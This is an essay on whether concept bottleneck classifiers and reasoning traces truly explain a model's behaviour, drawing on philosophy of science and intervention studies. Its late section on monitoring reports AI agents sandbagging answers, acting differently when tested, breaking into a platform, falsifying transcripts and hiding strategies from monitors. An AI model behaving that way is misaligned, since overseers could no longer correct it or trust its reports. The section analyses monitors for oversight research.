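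Potochnik replies that the framework already solves the problem, so explanations that use a framework need not be treated as second best. She adds that if deep explanations were better, scientists should be trying to replace terms such as "fitness", "camouflage" and "predator" with physical descriptions, but they seldom do. What belongs in the framework depends on what people want to know. An explanation of Mars's orbit can usually ignore the pull of the other planets, but that pull becomes the main subject if someone asks why the orbit departs slightly from the path the sun alone would produce.

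Scientific practice is good evidence that scientists can explain something without knowing how its components work. It is weaker evidence about concept detectors, because biologists can check the facts they take as given. For example, they can watch a lynx eat a hare without knowing how the lynx's muscles work. The equivalent check for a beak detector is to edit the beak in the photograph and see whether the concept score changes.

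The distinction between levels and stages also affects what Strevens's rule would require. If the question is why the model chose this label given these scores, the detector belongs to the earlier history of the scores. Explaining it would be elongation, which even Strevens treats as optional. Only the label head would need deepening, and it consists of a few multiplications and additions. If the question starts from the photograph, the detector is a step within the explanation, and Strevens's rule would require an account of how it works. Potochnik's view is more permissive and could accept an explanation that simply assumes the detector responds to beaks. In the hawk model, however, the detector responds to the sky, so the explanation would fail even on Potochnik's view.

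## When is an opaque component a gap in the explanation?

On Potochnik's view, an explanation can take the detector's response to beaks as given, provided the detector does respond to beaks. But for philosophers who defend mechanistic explanation, explaining a system's behaviour means describing the parts that produce it, what each part does and how the parts are organised. If nobody can say more about a part than its name, the explanation has a gap there, even if the name is accurate.

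### Sketches and filler terms

In *When mechanistic models explain*, Craver places descriptions of a mechanism on a scale. Models at one end only reproduce the behaviour. Ptolemy's system of circles, for example, predicts where the planets will appear but doesn't explain why they move. A mechanism sketch goes further and describes some of the parts and activities, but has gaps. An ideally complete description, at the other end, covers everything relevant to every aspect of the behaviour. Few models, if any, are that complete, and one that was would be too detailed for anyone to learn from.

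Some sketches mark their gaps with a question mark or an empty box. Others cover them with what Craver calls filler terms, such as "encode", "process" or "represent", which name an activity without describing how it works. A filler term does no harm if scientists treat it as a placeholder for future work, or if they can replace it with something they already understand, as biologists can with "coding" in DNA. If they forget that it stands for an unknown process, it becomes a barrier to progress and leaves them with "only an illusion of understanding".

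Craver's main example is the equation that Hodgkin and Huxley published in 1952 for the electrical signal in a squid's nerve fibre:

I = C dV/dt + G_K n⁴(V − V_K) + G_Na m³h(V − V_Na) + G_l(V − V_l)

I is the total current across the fibre's membrane. The first term is the current that charges the membrane, and the other three are the currents that potassium, sodium and other ions carry. V is the voltage relative to its resting value, and V_K, V_Na and V_l are the voltages at which each of these currents would stop. Each G is a maximum conductance, a measure of how easily ions can cross. The variables n, m and h change with voltage and time and determine how much of the maximum is available at each moment.

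Hodgkin and Huxley's equation predicted the signal's shape, speed and threshold, but they insisted that it only described how the membrane's permeability changed. The term m³h suggested a mechanism in which three particles have to move into place while a fourth stays out of the way. They wrote that the equation's success was no evidence for this mechanism, because equations of a very different form might have worked equally well. Biologists could explain the changes in permeability only after they found that proteins in the membrane form channels that open and close. For years "channel" was a filler term too. At meetings between 1965 and 1973, prominent scientists would ask anyone who used the word to declare first that it implied nothing about a mechanism.

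The explanation of the hawk label is similar. The label head's formula shows exactly how the label depends on the beak score, but not why the score has the value it does. However, the beak score is a real variable that experimenters can read and change, whereas nobody had found anything in the membrane that corresponded to m or h. A concept bottleneck model (CBM) therefore comes with a sketch as well as a summary of its behaviour. In the sketch, the label head is filled in and the detector is a box marked "detects curved beaks".

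That phrase is an honest placeholder in a technical paper that calls the detector a black box. But on a screen that shows a birdwatcher "hawk, because of the curved beak", nothing marks it as provisional, and the birdwatcher will probably assume that somebody understands how the model recognises a beak. The phrase can also hide more than "encode" does, because it is a claim about what the detector responds to. Editing photographs can show whether that claim is true, but not how the detector works.

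Craver thinks mechanisms are worth knowing because they let us answer more questions about what would happen under other conditions. He cites experiments by Daniel Povinelli in which chimpanzees used a stick to push a peanut out of a clear tube. When the tube had a trap in its floor, three of seven chimpanzees learned to insert the stick at the end farther from the peanut, which kept it out of the trap. Povinelli then turned the tube over, so that the trap was on top and could no longer catch anything. The chimpanzees kept inserting the stick at the far end, so they seem to have learned a rule that worked without learning why it worked.

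Someone who knows only from tests that a detector's score tracks beaks is in a similar position. The pattern held in the photographs they tried, but snow, a new camera or a half-hidden bird might break it, and they would find out only when it happened. Someone who knew how the detector worked could predict some of these failures. This is the best argument against ending the explanation at the interface, because the explanation relies on the detector tracking beaks in all photographs, but this was tested on only a limited set.

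Craver accepts some higher-level explanations. Snell's law, which gives the angle at which a beam of light bends when it enters glass, can explain why a particular beam bent by a particular amount, but not why light bends at all. Hodgkin and Huxley had set out to explain the changes in conductance, so an equation that took those changes as given could not satisfy them. Similarly, the closed detector is a gap for someone who asks about the photograph, but not for someone who asks only how the scores led to the label.

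### The homunculus regress

A component is a more serious kind of gap if it does what the explanation was meant to explain. The philosopher Jerry Fodor made fun of this with an account in which people tie their shoes because a little man inside them, a homunculus, follows a rulebook for tying shoes. To explain how he follows the rulebook, we would need another little man inside him, and so on without end.

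In the 1970s, Daniel Dennett proposed a way to explain intelligence without leaving an intelligent part unexplained. Gessell and De Brigard (2018) quote the passage at length in *The Discontinuity of Levels in Cognitive Science*. Dennett describes a programmer who wants a computer to understand questions in English. The programmer first divides the job among subsystems that evaluate, remember and discriminate. These subsystems are homunculi, but each has a smaller job than the whole. The programmer then divides each of them into still less clever homunculi, until the only tasks left are as simple as picking the larger of two numbers. A machine can do these tasks, so no intelligence remains to be explained. In *The Fallacy of the Homuncular Fallacy*, Figdor divides this proposal into three conditions: the parts' abilities must differ from the ability of the whole, they must be simpler, and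 the division must continue until no part needs intelligence.

A CBM makes some progress by this standard, because reporting whether a beak is curved is a smaller task than choosing among 200 species. But the detector still has to find the bird, locate its head and allow for pose and lighting, which is much of what makes species hard to recognise. The label head only multiplies and adds, so nearly all the difficult work remains in the detector.

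Unlike with brains, nobody doubts that dividing a neural network into simpler parts ends in simple arithmetic, so there is no danger of an endless series of little men. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* describes the resulting paradox: researchers know the lowest level of a network exactly and can repeat any experiment on it perfectly, yet they don't understand the system. For the beak detector, they lack the middle of Dennett's hierarchy, the successively simpler jobs that connect recognising a beak with multiplying two numbers.

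A chain of thought is a harder case. Suppose someone asks how a model worked out that soup stays warm longer in a foam cup, and the answer is that it wrote "foam insulates well" and drew the conclusion. To write that sentence, the network had to understand the question, recall that foam insulates and recognise that this was relevant. The explanation needed to account for these abilities, but the opaque component that wrote the chain of thought may have all of them.

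The trace still divides the task into steps, even if the same network produces all of them. Each step can be easier than the whole problem, which is why writing a trace can improve the answer. But dividing the task explains little about how the network chooses the next step. Even when a solver does the calculation, the opaque model still has to turn the question into a program.

### Is the homuncular fallacy a fallacy?

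Figdor argues that scientists regularly attribute the same ability to a part as to the whole, and that this isn't a mistake. A piano string vibrates partly because its molecules vibrate, and an animal may digest its food partly because parasites inside it digest. We learn something about the animal's digestion from the explanation that cites the parasites, although we will also want to know how the parasites digest. The explanation is incomplete, but it isn't circular or empty.

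Defenders of Dennett's conditions might reply that a part has only a reduced version of the ability, so a group of neurons doesn't really remember or predict. Figdor answers that they can't assume this and have to investigate whether the part has the ability. For example, the computer scientists Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto used data on animals to develop a model of learning by prediction, and suggested that it might also apply to groups of neurons. Two decades later, other researchers used the model to simulate real patterns of neural activity.

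According to Figdor, repeating an ability is harmless when we have some familiarity with the ability and there is an objective standard for deciding what has it. Rotation meets both conditions, because everyone has seen a spinning top and the equations of angular momentum apply equally to planets and atomic nuclei. Figdor thinks psychology is now acquiring such standards. One example is the drift-diffusion model, in which a decision-maker accumulates evidence until the evidence reaches a threshold. The model captures how people make more mistakes when they hurry. Researchers have also used it to study decisions in fruit flies, without knowing beforehand whether it would fit them.

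This is a good answer to the charge that a trace explains reasoning by more reasoning. It doesn't close the gap, because Figdor agrees that an explanation is incomplete until someone describes how the parts do what they do. Anyone who uses names such as "detects curved beaks" also has to meet the demand for an objective standard. If that standard is agreement with class-level labels, a detector that recognises species instead of beak shape will meet it.

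Dennett later revised his picture. In a 2017 book that Gessell and De Brigard quote, he says that neurons play "more enterprising and idiosyncratic roles" than those of the obedient clerks he had imagined. He still thinks the division ends in mindless parts, but he now looks for them inside neurons, among proteins and microtubules. Gessell and De Brigard describe some of the complications, such as neurons passing signals through direct links between cells and releasing chemicals that affect whole circuits.

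They argue that this change creates a problem for Dennett's method, because the components someone posits from the top down may not match any units someone else finds from the bottom up. A psychologist who starts from memory might divide it into an encoder and a retriever, while a neuroscientist who starts from the cells might find a network that predicts some property P. P may not appear anywhere in the psychologist's division.

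In a CBM, the architecture guarantees one such match, since the model contains a layer of scores between two parts. The detector has no similar guarantee inside it, because training doesn't require it to find the head, then the beak, and then measure the curve, even if an engineer might expect those steps. The count module that learned to recognise dogs itself shows that a learned part can take over work its designers had assigned to another part.

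### Faithful down to which part?

*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* defines precisely what it means for an explanation to match a model's inner workings. Let xᵢ be the activations the model produces at layer i, and sᵢ the activations the explanation implies there. The explanation has explanatory faithfulness to the extent that sᵢ matches xᵢ at every layer, over a chosen set of inputs. Behavioural faithfulness requires only that the final outputs match.

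By this definition, a description of the hawk model that stops at its modules does well from the scores onward, because the label head computes the formula in the description. But it implies no values for the dozens of layers inside a detector such as Inception-v3, so it does badly when the explanation has to start from the photograph. It may not even be behaviourally faithful, because if a person has to supply the beak score by looking at the photograph, the explanation will give the model's outputs only when the detector agrees with that person.

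The paper also says that a causal-mechanistic explanation must run from cause to effect "without any unexplained gaps", which seems to rule out a closed detector. But it adds that the right level of precision depends on the interpreter's purpose, and at a coarse enough scale the chain from photograph to score to label has no missing step. We therefore can't use the requirement to decide whether the detector is a gap until someone has chosen a scale. The paper treats a chain of thought separately, as an explanation of a whole system that runs a network repeatedly and feeds its output back in. A mechanistic explanation in the paper's sense explains the probabilities that the network gives to the next token.

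*From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* builds on this definition but doesn't rely on layers. A network's layers need not be its real units of computation, because engineers can sometimes merge several layers into one or spread one over several. The paper instead divides a model into components and the connections between them, and it requires two interpretations of each component to agree, one based on the component's place in the structure and the other on what it computes. Without the second interpretation, a label may not reflect the component's real function, as happened with "curved beak" in the hawk model.

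The interpretation must also be detailed enough for someone to rebuild each component that it explains. If f is the function a component computes and f* is the function that someone could rebuild from the description, the condition is:

d(f, f*) ≤ ε

Here d measures the difference between the two functions and ε is the largest difference the interpreter will accept. The condition excludes empty descriptions such as "a mathematical function", which is true of the detector but doesn't give anyone enough information to rebuild it.

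Suppose an engineer reads "detects curved beaks" and builds a detector that does exactly that. For the hawk on a new background, it might give 0.9 where the original gives 0.2, and a difference of 0.7 means the description fails for any reasonable ε. "Responds to open sky" would probably do much better. However, "detects curved beaks" may pass if the comparison includes only ordinary photographs in which curved beaks and open sky go together. More generally, the paper argues that a comparison on natural data shows only that the explanation fits what people observe, and that a causal claim needs data from interventions.

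For a model described only down to its modules, this standard is more lenient than matching activations at every layer. Either of the two detector descriptions could pass without revealing anything about the detector's insides, because the standard concerns what each component computes, not how. If the whole model counts as a single component, the standard requires only behavioural faithfulness. Its strictness therefore depends on how the model is divided.

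### Where to cut and where to stop

Mechanists have had trouble with the same choice. In *New Mechanistic Explanation and the Need for Explanatory Constraints*, Franklin-Hall (2016) uses the example of a neuron that receives chemical signals and then releases its own. The textbook account describes channels, ions and membranes. Franklin-Hall invents a rival account that divides the neuron into four large chunks, from one end to the other. The incoming signal changes the first chunk, which changes the second, and so on until the last chunk releases the chemicals. This account describes real parts in the right causal order, but it explains almost nothing.

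Mechanists need a rule that accepts channels and rejects quarter-neurons, and Franklin-Hall argues that they don't have one. Craver says that real parts can be detected with several independent instruments, can be used to change other things, exist under normal conditions and have stable properties. Quarter-neurons meet all these conditions. They also pass a more sophisticated test, which requires that changing the part can change what the whole does and that activating the whole can change what the part does. Mechanists could accept whichever parts scientists use, but then their theory would describe scientific practice without explaining it.

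Someone could just as easily give a useless account of the beak detector's internals. They could divide its layers into four blocks and report that the photograph changes the first block, which changes the second, and so on until the fourth produces a score of 0.88. Experiments would confirm every step. More detail about a component therefore does not always explain more, and a critic who calls the detector a gap should be able to say what kind of account would fill it.

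Franklin-Hall also asks where the division should stop. Many mechanists hold that treating the whole system as a black box explains nothing, but that describing the parts one level down is enough, without continuing to atoms. Yet if opening the first box adds to an explanation, opening the boxes inside it should add more. If researchers replaced "detects curved beaks" with "finds the head" and "detects curved edges", anyone who had objected to the old phrase could object to both new ones.

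This argument doesn't show that the interface is the right place to stop. Defenders of CBMs aren't satisfied with a network that only outputs "hawk", so they look inside it. They too need a reason not to look inside its components, and conditional irrelevance gives them that reason where it holds.

*From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* suggests another possible answer, based on how long a description has to be:

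description length = wiring + components

Dividing a component is worthwhile if it simplifies the components by more than it complicates the wiring between them. Suppose a full description of the beak detector takes 1,000 units of information as a single piece. If three simpler parts take 200 units each and the wiring takes 100, the total falls to 700. If dividing further reduces the parts to a combined 500 units but raises the wiring to 400, the total rises to 900. By this measure, the researchers should stop at three parts. Four arbitrary blocks of layers would save little or nothing, since each would be about as hard to describe as before.

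People can't always understand a short description, so the paper also counts the units needed to relate the components to human concepts. A division improves the explanation only if it saves at least as many units of description as it adds to this second count. In the example, dividing the detector into three parts saves 300 units. If the parts don't correspond to anything people have a word for, and relating them to human concepts takes 400 more units than before, the closed detector gives the better explanation.

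This is the most definite rule available, but its second quantity depends on the interpreter, and the paper acknowledges that nobody has a universal way to measure it. In practice, researchers would have to make the description as short as possible and hope that shorter descriptions are easier to understand. The paper connects that hope with a conjecture that people can understand most of the important behaviour of such models.

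### Black boxes in epidemiology

Epidemiologists face a similar choice when they know that something causes a disease but not how. *Inferring causation in epidemiology* (2011) finds two opposite stances in the field. On the mechanistic stance, researchers may infer a cause only if they have identified the mechanism behind the association, while on the black box stance they can and should infer causes from their evidence without identifying the mechanism.

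DiMarco (2022), in *Wishful Intelligibility, Black Boxes, and Epidemiological Explanation*, argues that filling in a black box can mislead scientists. Learning about the steps between a cause and its effect makes the relationship seem easier to understand, but it can lead scientists to misjudge how stable the relationship is, meaning how well it holds when circumstances change. DiMarco uses the term "wishful intelligibility" for this mistake of misjudging the limitations of some feature of an explanation.

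Suppose a diet prevents heart attacks in one country, and researchers discover that it lowers cholesterol. They may then expect the diet to work wherever it lowers cholesterol. But if the benefit also depends on something common in that country and rare in others, knowing this one step will have made them too confident. Without that knowledge, they might have been more careful to test the diet elsewhere.

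The same could happen with the hawk model. Researchers might open the detector, find a unit that responds to curved edges and conclude that the beak score depends on beaks. The unit could really respond to curved edges and still contribute very little to the score, most of which comes from the sky. Pasting the bird onto new backgrounds would reveal this without opening the detector. DiMarco's argument weakens Craver's case that knowing the mechanism helps people predict failures, because partial knowledge of a mechanism can also make them stop looking for failures.

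However, it doesn't justify stopping at the interface. Epidemiologists who don't examine the mechanism of a disease still study how the disease depends on its suspected cause. For a detector, the equivalent is changing the photographs and observing how the scores change. Changing only the scores would be like studying a disease's effects on patients without studying its cause.

### Reliable, faithful and still different from the world

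Opening every component would still leave open whether the model matches the world. Oh and Jin consider scientists who explain a model in order to learn about the thing it predicts. These scientists have evidence that the model is reliable, meaning its predictions match what happens, and that the explanation is faithful, meaning it describes the model correctly. Oh and Jin argue that even perfect reliability and faithfulness can't show that the model works the way the world does. They give three cases, ordered from least to most agreement between the model and the world.

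Their first case comes from a 2021 study by DeGrave and others of networks that detected COVID-19 from chest x-rays. Maps of the important pixels highlighted the image edges and the markers that label the left or right side of the body. Swapping a marker between a positive and a negative x-ray changed the output much more than swapping a random patch of the same size, so the networks did rely on the markers, as the maps indicated. The markers were informative only because the positive and negative x-rays came from different sources. At new hospitals, the networks lost about half their performance. The maps highlighted the markers in the same way as cloudy areas of the lung, and telling which were signs of disease required medical knowledge.

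In the second case, the misleading feature predicts the disease correctly in all the available data. Suppose that sick patients lie differently from healthy ones in every group doctors can test. A model that detects the disease and a model that detects the posture will make the same predictions, so more tests of this kind can't distinguish them. Researchers would have to break the link between posture and disease, either by editing an image or by finding a ward that positions everyone the same way. To do either, they already need to know something about the disease that they can't learn from the model or its explanation.

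The third case has no misleading features. Suppose one model predicts the planets' positions from gravity and another from a version of Ptolemy's circles, and both are always right. Faithful explanations would describe gravity in the first model and circles in the second, so reliability and faithfulness can't show which model matches the solar system. A scientist who had only the first model would believe something true, but partly by luck. Oh and Jin conclude that an explained model can suggest how the world might work, provided that outside evidence makes the suggestion worth taking seriously, but can't by itself establish how the world does work.

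One reply is to build the world's structure into the model from the start. Oh and Jin accept that this can work, but they point out that the structure then comes from the modeller's assumptions and goes only as deep as the modeller specifies. In their view, a model that has to pass through the right parts can't use posture in place of disease, but it can still carry out each step in its own way.

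A concept bottleneck is a weaker constraint than the one they describe, because the detector can still compute its "curved beak" score from the sky. Even a score that tracked beaks perfectly could come from steps unlike anything in human vision. It could still be right to say that the model chose "hawk" because of the beak, but claiming that people recognise beaks by the same steps would require evidence from people.

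## Which purposes need more than faithfulness at the interface?

Most people who use a classifier have no interest in how human vision works. They may want to know what the model will do next, fix a mistake, dispute a decision, use the model somewhere new, or catch it misbehaving. Each of these purposes calls for different evidence:

| Purpose | Interface faithfulness | Tracking | Component account |
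|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting the output for other interface values | Needed | Not needed | Not needed |
| Correcting a score by hand | Needed | The label head must use the score as a sign of the named concept | Not needed |
| Contesting a decision | Needed | Needed for the case in dispute | Seldom needed |
| Relying on the model when conditions change | Not enough | Needed under the new conditions | Useful for conditions nobody can test |
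| Monitoring for misconduct | Helpful | Needed, with known error rates | Needed to rule out concealment that tests would miss |

Predicting the output for other interface values requires the least beyond faithfulness at the interface. The hawk formula gives the label for every pair of scores, wherever the scores come from. If the model has a bypass, the prediction holds only if the information passing through the bypass stays the same.

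The screen also has to show what the label head receives. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) reports a user study in which people saw each feature as either detected or not detected, although the label head used graded scores. The instructions warned that the same set of detected features could lead to different labels. In the hawk model, beak scores of 0.55 and 0.9 might both appear as "curved beak". With a talon score of 0.2, the label head outputs −0.15 for the first and 0.9 for the second, so the labels differ and the screen doesn't show why.

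### Correcting a score by hand

In a test-time intervention on a concept bottleneck model (CBM), a person replaces a concept score that looks wrong, and the label head recomputes the label. The new label depends on how the label head learned to use that score.

Suppose the hawk model's detector and label head trained together. The head gives the beak score a weight of 3 because the score follows the sky, which was a good sign of a hawk in the training photographs. Another head learned from people's annotations of beaks and talons. Those annotations included parrots, which have curved beaks too, so this head needs both features:

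hawk score = 2 × (curved beak) + 2 × (talons) − 3

A user looks at two photographs taken in a wood, one of a parrot and one of a hawk. Both beaks are plainly curved, but the detector scored them low, so the user sets each beak score to 1.

| Photograph | Beak and talon scores | Jointly trained head, before and after | Head trained on annotations, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parrot | 0.1 and 0.2 | −1.5, then 1.2 | −2.4, then −0.6 |
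| Hawk | 0.2 and 0.9 | −0.5, then 1.9 | −0.8, then 0.8 |

After the correction, the head trained on annotations labels both birds correctly. With the jointly trained head, the correction fixes the hawk's label but changes the parrot's to "hawk". The user was right about both beaks, but this head uses a high score as evidence of open sky, and there was none behind the parrot.

In experiments, correcting a model's concept values has sometimes raised its accuracy and sometimes lowered it. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports that accuracy rose steadily as experimenters corrected more groups of concepts in models trained to limit leakage. Moreau and colleagues found the same for their low-leakage model, but a competing model became less accurate when they put in the true concept values.

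*Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo et al., 2026) measured the effect as a change in loss, using bird photographs from CUB and 80 sets of 50 concepts. The loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct species. The label heads also received unnamed activations, which corrections left unchanged. In models with ordinary training, correcting all 50 concepts raised the average loss by 0.0198, so the probability of the correct species typically fell by about 2%. When training also included Espinosa Zarlenga's loss term, computed with every concept correct, the same correction lowered the average loss by 0.0019, so the probability typically rose by about 0.2%.

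Few users would correct 50 concepts, so Verghese and colleagues also corrected them one at a time in 512 random orders. Even with the extra loss term, the average loss rose above its uncorrected level at some point in 91.2% of the orders. Penalising steps that raise the loss reduced this share to 51.4%. An order counts even if the loss rises by only a hundred-millionth, so the percentages make the harm look worse than it was. The largest rise averaged 0.0054 without the penalty and 0.0004 with it.

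They suggest that a correction can produce a combination absent from the label head's training data, such as a corrected score alongside unnamed activations that match the original score. This can happen even with a complete list of concepts if some of them normally occur together. Two errors can also cancel out, so correcting only one makes the prediction worse.

Verghese and colleagues also proved that corrections can be arbitrarily harmful even when Espinosa Zarlenga's two conditions for benign leakage hold almost exactly. Espinosa Zarlenga, a co-author of the paper, had already written that no property of the concept scores alone could guarantee useful corrections, because their usefulness also depends on the label head.

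Less harm doesn't always mean better corrections, since a model that ignored every correction would do no harm at all. Lai, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Harm Misleads*, therefore measured harm and benefit separately:

loss after correction = loss before + harm − useful gain

One study compared two ways of training models to classify breast ultrasound images as benign or malignant from six features that radiologists describe, such as a lump's shape and margin. One method minimised the average loss over possible corrections, and the other minimised the worst loss. Harm averages the rises in loss over all corrections, and useful gain averages the falls. Starting from the same uncorrected predictions, the worst-case method did less harm in all 21 comparisons, but it reduced useful gain by even more. On one public collection, harm fell by 0.039 and useful gain by 0.073.

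In a further test with two corrected features per image, choosing the model with less harm meant rescuing fewer wrong diagnoses. The difference was between 0.7 and 3.4 percentage points of all cases. The models were poor at detecting the features. A separate set of 146 cases showed a difference in the same direction, but the result was too uncertain to rule out no difference.

Lai and colleagues also examined the penalty that Verghese and colleagues proposed. With the uncorrected predictions held fixed, the penalised model kept only 8.5% of the harm from single corrections, but also only 9.3% of the benefit. It had mostly stopped responding to corrections. Someone who wants to correct a model therefore needs to know how often corrections help as well as how often they hurt.

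### People who can edit the scores

All these experiments inserted annotated values automatically. Bogani and colleagues studied what people do, with 705 participants in two tasks. One group of 363 people classified emails as legitimate or fraudulent, and 342 others classified photographs as showing one of two sparrow species. Each person judged ten items, and the model was right about eight of them. The help they received varied, and so did the share of items they classified correctly:

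| Help from the model | Emails | Sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Predicted label | 81% | 79% |
| Label and six features | 83% | 82% |
| Label and six features that people could switch on or off | 83% | 83% |

Every kind of help was significantly better than none in the email task, but only the two kinds that included features were significantly better than none in the sparrow task. Adding features did not significantly improve on the label alone in either task. The comparison with no help is also weaker for the sparrows, because the researchers excluded 38% of their recruits, most for failing attention checks. Two thirds of those who failed had received no help.

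Seeing the features helped people resist the model's mistakes about emails. When the model was wrong, people who could see but not edit its features were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for people who saw only the label.

People mostly edited features the model had got wrong. In the sparrow task they switched 33% of the wrong features and 5% of the right ones, and in the email task they switched 22% of the wrong features and 9% of the right ones. About a third of those who could edit never did. The sparrow participants who edited at least once reached 86% accuracy overall, significantly above the label-only group (p = 0.049). They may have been more attentive, although Bogani and colleagues point out that excluding the non-editors made no such difference in the email task.

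Editing didn't improve accuracy on the emails, perhaps partly because there was little to gain. The model classified 92.3% of its test emails correctly, and its label head reached only about 93% when given the annotated features. Yet the detector found just 7% of the emails annotated as urging the reader to open an attachment, so the label could be right while an important feature on the screen was wrong.

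The sparrow task was a favourable case for corrections. The label head had learned from annotations, and the researchers had chosen photographs in which all six features were visible. People could therefore check each feature, which is harder with 112 attributes or an x-ray.

### Contesting a decision

Suppose a wildlife survey rejects a woman's record of a hawk because the model gave her photograph a "curved beak" score of 0.2. She can object that the rule is unreasonable, which requires knowing how the label depends on the scores. She can also point to the curved beak and ask the survey to correct the score. In the woodland hawk example above, correcting the score changes the label, so her objection succeeds.

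Even if she succeeded, the cause would remain, and the next person to photograph a hawk in a wood would have the same dispute. To show that the model is biased against woodland photographs, someone has to change the background and see whether the beak score changes.

This matters more when a model assesses people. If a score named "relevant experience" partly reflects an applicant's gender, the label head may treat everyone's score alike and still produce discriminatory decisions. An applicant who can see only the scores may not discover this. Resubmitting the same résumé with a different gender would provide evidence of it, even if no one understands the network. An explanation of the components could help identify other cases to check, but the complaint doesn't depend on one.

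A wrong score is also weak evidence that the label is wrong. In an exploratory analysis of the sparrow task, Bogani and colleagues looked only at photographs the model had labelled correctly. Among people who saw features they couldn't edit, each additional wrong feature reduced the odds of a correct answer by about 28%. People who could edit the features showed no such fall. The difference between the groups was significant (p = 0.042), but the fall in the first group was not significant on its own. The result suggests that visible mistakes can lead people to reject a correct label, and that editing lets them find out whether a mistake matters.

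### When conditions change

A survey team moves the hawk model from open fields to a forest. For simplicity, suppose the talon score is always 0.4, and the beak score is 0.9 when the sky is behind the bird and 0.2 when it isn't. The model then labels a bird a hawk when, and only when, the sky is behind it.

| | Open fields | Forest |
|---|---|---|
| Hawks photographed against the sky | 45 of 50 | 10 of 50 |
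| Other birds photographed against the sky | 5 of 50 | 10 of 50 |
| Correct labels | 90 of 100 | 50 of 100 |

In the forest, the model does no better than chance. Checking interface faithfulness again would not reveal the problem, because the formula still correctly describes how every label depends on the scores. Testing the model on the old photographs with changed backgrounds would have revealed it before the move.

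An account of the model's components could help predict failures in conditions that the team can't photograph or simulate in advance. The team would still need to check a sample of the model's labels after the move.

The value of hand corrections can change too. Lai and colleagues trained some models on images from one hospital. Compared with average-case training, worst-case training raised the loss after correction by 0.009 on other images from that hospital, but by 0.140 and 0.082 on two public collections. Someone who had tested the models only on the hospital's images would have badly underestimated the increase elsewhere. Espinosa Zarlenga also accepts that leakage can make corrections much less effective when conditions change.

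### Monitoring for misconduct

A monitor is a person or program that checks an AI agent's activity for signs of misconduct. It may see only the agent's actions, or its written reasoning as well. This reasoning can be useful evidence even though nobody understands the network that writes it. If an agent writes that it plans to break into a server, investigators can check the server's logs for the break-in, then rely on the logs rather than the reasoning to make their case.

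The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* describes a case from a study by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which a model wrote ten correct answers in its reasoning but submitted only five, two of which it had changed to wrong ones. Comparing the two texts was enough to show that something was wrong. The study also found that covert actions became more common when experimenters edited the traces to remove statements about being tested, and less common when they added such statements. The actions therefore depended partly on the text, which makes a trace more likely to reveal a plan. However, even a confession that had no effect on the action would be worth investigating.

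In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, quotes OpenAI's estimate that its monitoring of written reasoning, had it been running, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. Henry also notes that the agents had looked for ways to edit their transcripts. METR, an independent evaluator, found small falsified passages in about 7% of the transcripts it assessed and couldn't rule out that it had missed more convincing ones.

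Drawing conclusions is harder when a monitor finds nothing. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) reports a simulation by the UK's AI Security Institute in which one OpenAI model monitored another. The monitor missed 19% of the violations when it saw only the agent's actions, but 51% when it also read the full reasoning. OpenAI's documentation does not explain the increase or give the number of cases. A plausible justification in the reasoning might have led the monitor to classify a violation as harmless. In other tests that Exame mentions, reading the reasoning helped monitors find problems.

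Suppose one run in 100 contains a violation and the monitor wrongly flags 1% of clean runs. If it misses 19% of violations, an unflagged run has about a 0.2% chance of containing one, and a flagged run has a 45% chance. If it misses 51%, those chances are about 0.5% and 33%. We can calculate these chances from the monitor's error rates and the assumed violation rate without knowing how the agent writes its reasoning.

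However, the rates have to hold outside the test, and agents may behave differently when they suspect they are being tested. In a November study by OpenAI that Exame describes, six models wrote that they might be in an evaluation in 57% to 83.7% of attempts at one test, depending on the model. In the real use that OpenAI analysed, the range was 4.6% to 23.5%. Training can also change what models write, as when rewarding models for passing a monitor taught them to hide harmful strategies. No set of staged violations can cover every way an agent might conceal something, so ruling out concealment would require understanding the network itself.

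### Translating internal activity into text

One response is to monitor what happens inside the network. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) explains that Anthropic's team has shifted from trying to understand networks fully to doing work that can improve safety within 6 to 18 months, partly because models now do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way.

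*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a tool that translates a model's internal activity into text. The tool consists of two networks that start as copies of the model. The first turns a list of the model's internal numbers into a description, and the second estimates the numbers from that description. The two networks train together, and the reward depends on how closely the estimates match the originals.

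Anthropic used the tool to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. In one scenario, the model declined to blackmail an engineer and never wrote that the situation might be a test, but the translations described the situation as constructed. The Decoder reports that in ten of 16 evaluations, more than 5% of the translations contained signs that the model recognised a test, and that in most of the evaluations its written reasoning almost never mentioned one.

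The translator is itself an opaque component, and its text is an interface layer between two networks. Accurate recovery of the original numbers shows that the text carries information about them, but it doesn't show that the words mean what a reader would think. In principle, the two networks could use the wording as a private code, much as the jointly trained digit model used the position of a single pixel. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the training doesn't explicitly reward faithful descriptions, so they checked their findings with other methods, such as changing the prompt. They also found that the descriptions became more informative as training went on.

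Lindsey says that Anthropic now runs monitors based on tools of this kind in production, but that the tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. A suspicious translation, like a suspicious trace, can give investigators a reason to look further. But an innocent-looking translation is poor grounds for removing other safeguards until someone has measured how often the translator misses misconduct.

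### A model wording

A report on an explanation can keep its claims apart by giving each one its own paragraph. For the original hawk photograph, it might read:

> The model labelled this photograph "hawk". Its label head receives only two scores, here 0.9 for "curved beak" and 0.4 for "talons". Lowering the beak score to 0.1 changed the label, but lowering the talon score to zero did not. "Curved beak" is the developers' name for the score. Blurring the beak lowered the score only to 0.88, while replacing the background lowered it to 0.2, so in this photograph the score depends mainly on the background. The developers have not tested other birds, cameras or weather, and nobody knows how the detector computes the score. This explanation is not evidence that the bird has a curved beak, or that the model will recognise hawks in other surroundings.

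For an agent under monitoring, a report with invented figures might read:

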